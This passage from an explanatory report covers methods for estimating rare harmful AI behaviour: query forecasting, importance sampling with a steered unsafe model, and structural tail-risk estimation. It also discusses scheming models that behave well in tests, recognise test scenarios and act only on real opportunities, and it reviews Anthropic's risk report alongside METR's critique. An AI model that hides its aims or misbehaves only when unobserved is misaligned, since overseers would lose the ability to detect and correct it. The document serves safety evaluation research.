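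In this example, a developer who tested 1,000 queries and sampled one reply to each would probably have seen nothing wrong. The forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that elicits the behaviour about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written queries for each substance. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that the target model would write one particular sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any replies. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

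When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the worst query's true probability in 86% of forecasts. Across all test sizes, from 100 queries upwards, it did so in 72%. It underestimated the probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

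The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so an error of that size may not matter. But the forecasts have no margins of error, and a developer can't tell which ones are badly wrong.

The worst query isn't the only source of risk. The chance of at least one bad reply to n queries is

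1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high in their data even when every individual probability was low.

In a second experiment, closer to the behaviours in this report, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business might give a model. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They looked separately at questions for which no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not. For these questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the baseline's 18. The method was much better at forecasting how many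 system prompts would raise the probability of the bad answer above 50%. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the baseline's were off by a factor of over 10,000. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Replayed conversations nearly meet this assumption, though they can't include new uses. The assumption doesn't hold for people trying to misuse a model, because they change their requests when the first ones fail.

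The method also requires the danger to increase gradually from one query to the next. It would fail on a model like the one in Smith and colleagues' example, which misleads users called Alice. If one query in 50,000 comes from an Alice, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

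Estimating a small probability for even one query takes a lot of sampling. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round refusals. They took the single reply each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 replies to each request. A judge decided which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
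|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, so the judge's mistakes could account for some of the right-hand column. The actual rate was probably lower, at least on Olmo 3 and Phi-4, because their figures would otherwise be higher.

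To get small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. The evaluator makes an unsafe version of the target model, samples replies from that, and then gives each reply a weight to undo the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes reply x, q(x) the probability that the unsafe version writes it, and h(x) the judge's verdict, which is 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. With k replies from the unsafe version, the estimate is

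r̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

A reply that the unsafe version writes 2,000 times as often as the target model does counts as 1/2,000 of a case. The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version has some chance of writing each harmful reply that the target model could write.

Suppose the target model gives a harmful reply one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives one time in five, with the same mix of harmful replies. Each harmful reply from the unsafe version then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the target model's true rate. Sampling 500 replies from the target model itself would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

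Real weights vary widely. If the unsafe version writes in a style the target model would hardly ever use, most weights are close to zero, and one or two large ones determine the result. The researchers therefore keep the two models similar. They create the unsafe version by calculating a pattern from the difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding that pattern to its activity. They can also blend the unsafe version's word choices with the target model's, or let it write only the first part of a reply before the target model takes over. Words the target model writes itself have a ratio of 1, so they add nothing to the variation in the weights. The researchers choose the best combination by searching on a tenth of the requests.

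The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions each, and it helped most with flattery, which was rarer.

Those comparisons can't confirm the smallest estimates, though. The benchmark was 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which would contain only about one harmful reply at a probability of one in 10,000. The paper gives one probability for Phi-4 as five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check. Also, if the unsafe version almost never produces one kind of harm that the target model does produce, a sample of 500 will probably miss it. The estimate can then be too low without any sign of it in the weights.

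Rewording a request greatly changed the probability of a harmful reply. The researchers had Grok 3 write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, none meant to trick the model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who had measured the original wording very precisely would have learned little about the risk when people phrase the question differently.

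Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, which would put versions of nearly every question in both groups. Predicting the worst case among new questions would be harder.

Activation steering requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem for models that evaluators can only query. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. An agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands of words, and its importance weight would be the product of a ratio for every word, so importance weights would probably vary far more than for single replies.

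### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling still needs the unsafe version to produce some cases of the behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an attempt by the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, to do without them. The aim is to estimate from a model's internal structure how likely a catastrophic action is, even if nobody can find an input that causes one.

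Its illustration involves a detector that calls an action catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. Suppose researchers find the feature of the model that drives each quantity, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

The chance of all 20 features occurring together is too small for any amount of sampling to measure, but only if the features are independent. If one cause switches them all on, the chance could be as high as one in 100. An intention to do harm might be such a cause.

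A more general version follows the model's calculation layer by layer. It starts from a statistical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and finds the bell curve that best matches the activity in the next layer. It repeats this up to the final output and uses the last curve to estimate the probability that the detector will fire, without having to run a catastrophic input through the model.

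Each approximation is designed to fit typical activity well, but the answer depends on very unusual activity. For example, the Alignment Research Center suggests that an internal feature for lethality might be informative about catastrophes but nearly useless for describing ordinary behaviour, so a method that fits ordinary behaviour could ignore it. In the experiments the centre describes, these methods had not beaten importance sampling. They also need a detector that recognises most catastrophes without interfering with useful work, and the centre says it doesn't yet know how to build one.

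### Models that wait for an opportunity

All these methods treat misbehaviour as an accident that happens at some rate. That seems reasonable for made-up facts or careless flattery. A model that deliberately hides bad intentions would be different, because it could choose when to act. Alignment Research Center researchers describe an engineering assistant that behaves well throughout its training but looks for chances to cause harm once the harm would be real. For such a model, counting cases during tests would be the wrong method, because it would misbehave only outside them.

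The rate of such behaviour is a product of two probabilities:

r = P(real opportunity) × P(model acts | real opportunity)

Suppose an agent gets unsupervised control of important servers in one task out of 1,000, and would misuse it every time. If the test contains no such opportunities, or only ones that the agent recognises as fake, the evaluator could collect three million transcripts without seeing any misuse. The zero-count bound would then be one in a million, even though the true rate is one in 1,000. Collecting more transcripts from the same test would push the bound even further below the true rate.

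A clean test is more reassuring the more likely a scheming model would be to give itself away. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is scheming. If a scheming model had a 95% chance of slipping up during the test, a clean result would reduce the 5% to about 0.3%. If it had only a 5% chance of slipping up, the 5% would fall to 4.8%. The count is zero in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell from it how likely a scheming model was to slip up.

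The Alignment Research Center argues that even a model skilled at deception will occasionally mistake a test for reality. Its probability of catastrophic action in tests should therefore be higher than a harmless model's, though perhaps far too low for sampling to detect. This is a large part of why the Center wants to estimate such tiny probabilities. The estimate could be rough, because a harmless model is very unlikely to cause a complicated catastrophe by chance.

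Evaluators can also create the opportunities themselves and measure P(model acts | opportunity), which may not be small. If a model passes up 300 varied and convincing opportunities, that probability is below about 1%, and if real opportunities arise in one task out of 1,000, the overall rate is below about one in 100,000. This is a much better use of 300 transcripts than sampling ordinary conversations. But it works only if the model finds the opportunities convincing, and recent models often suspect that shutdown and sabotage scenarios are tests.

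Developers who argue that a model is safe use other evidence besides low counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment affecting most of their behaviour is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Its four arguments for the claim about severe misalignment draw on test results, earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments and how the company trained the current models. Among other limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

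METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

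The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it is not an independent measurement of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its own conclusions didn't change. METR had reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its agreement that the risk was low again depended partly on the models' limited capabilities, and it warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in the evaluations.

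If METR is right, the low rates that Anthropic observed are decent evidence against frequent, careless misbehaviour in situations like the tested ones, but much weaker evidence that a model has no harmful aims it would act on given a real chance. For a while, a safety argument can rely on the model's limited capabilities instead, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. But a more capable successor could produce the same clean transcripts and be far more dangerous.
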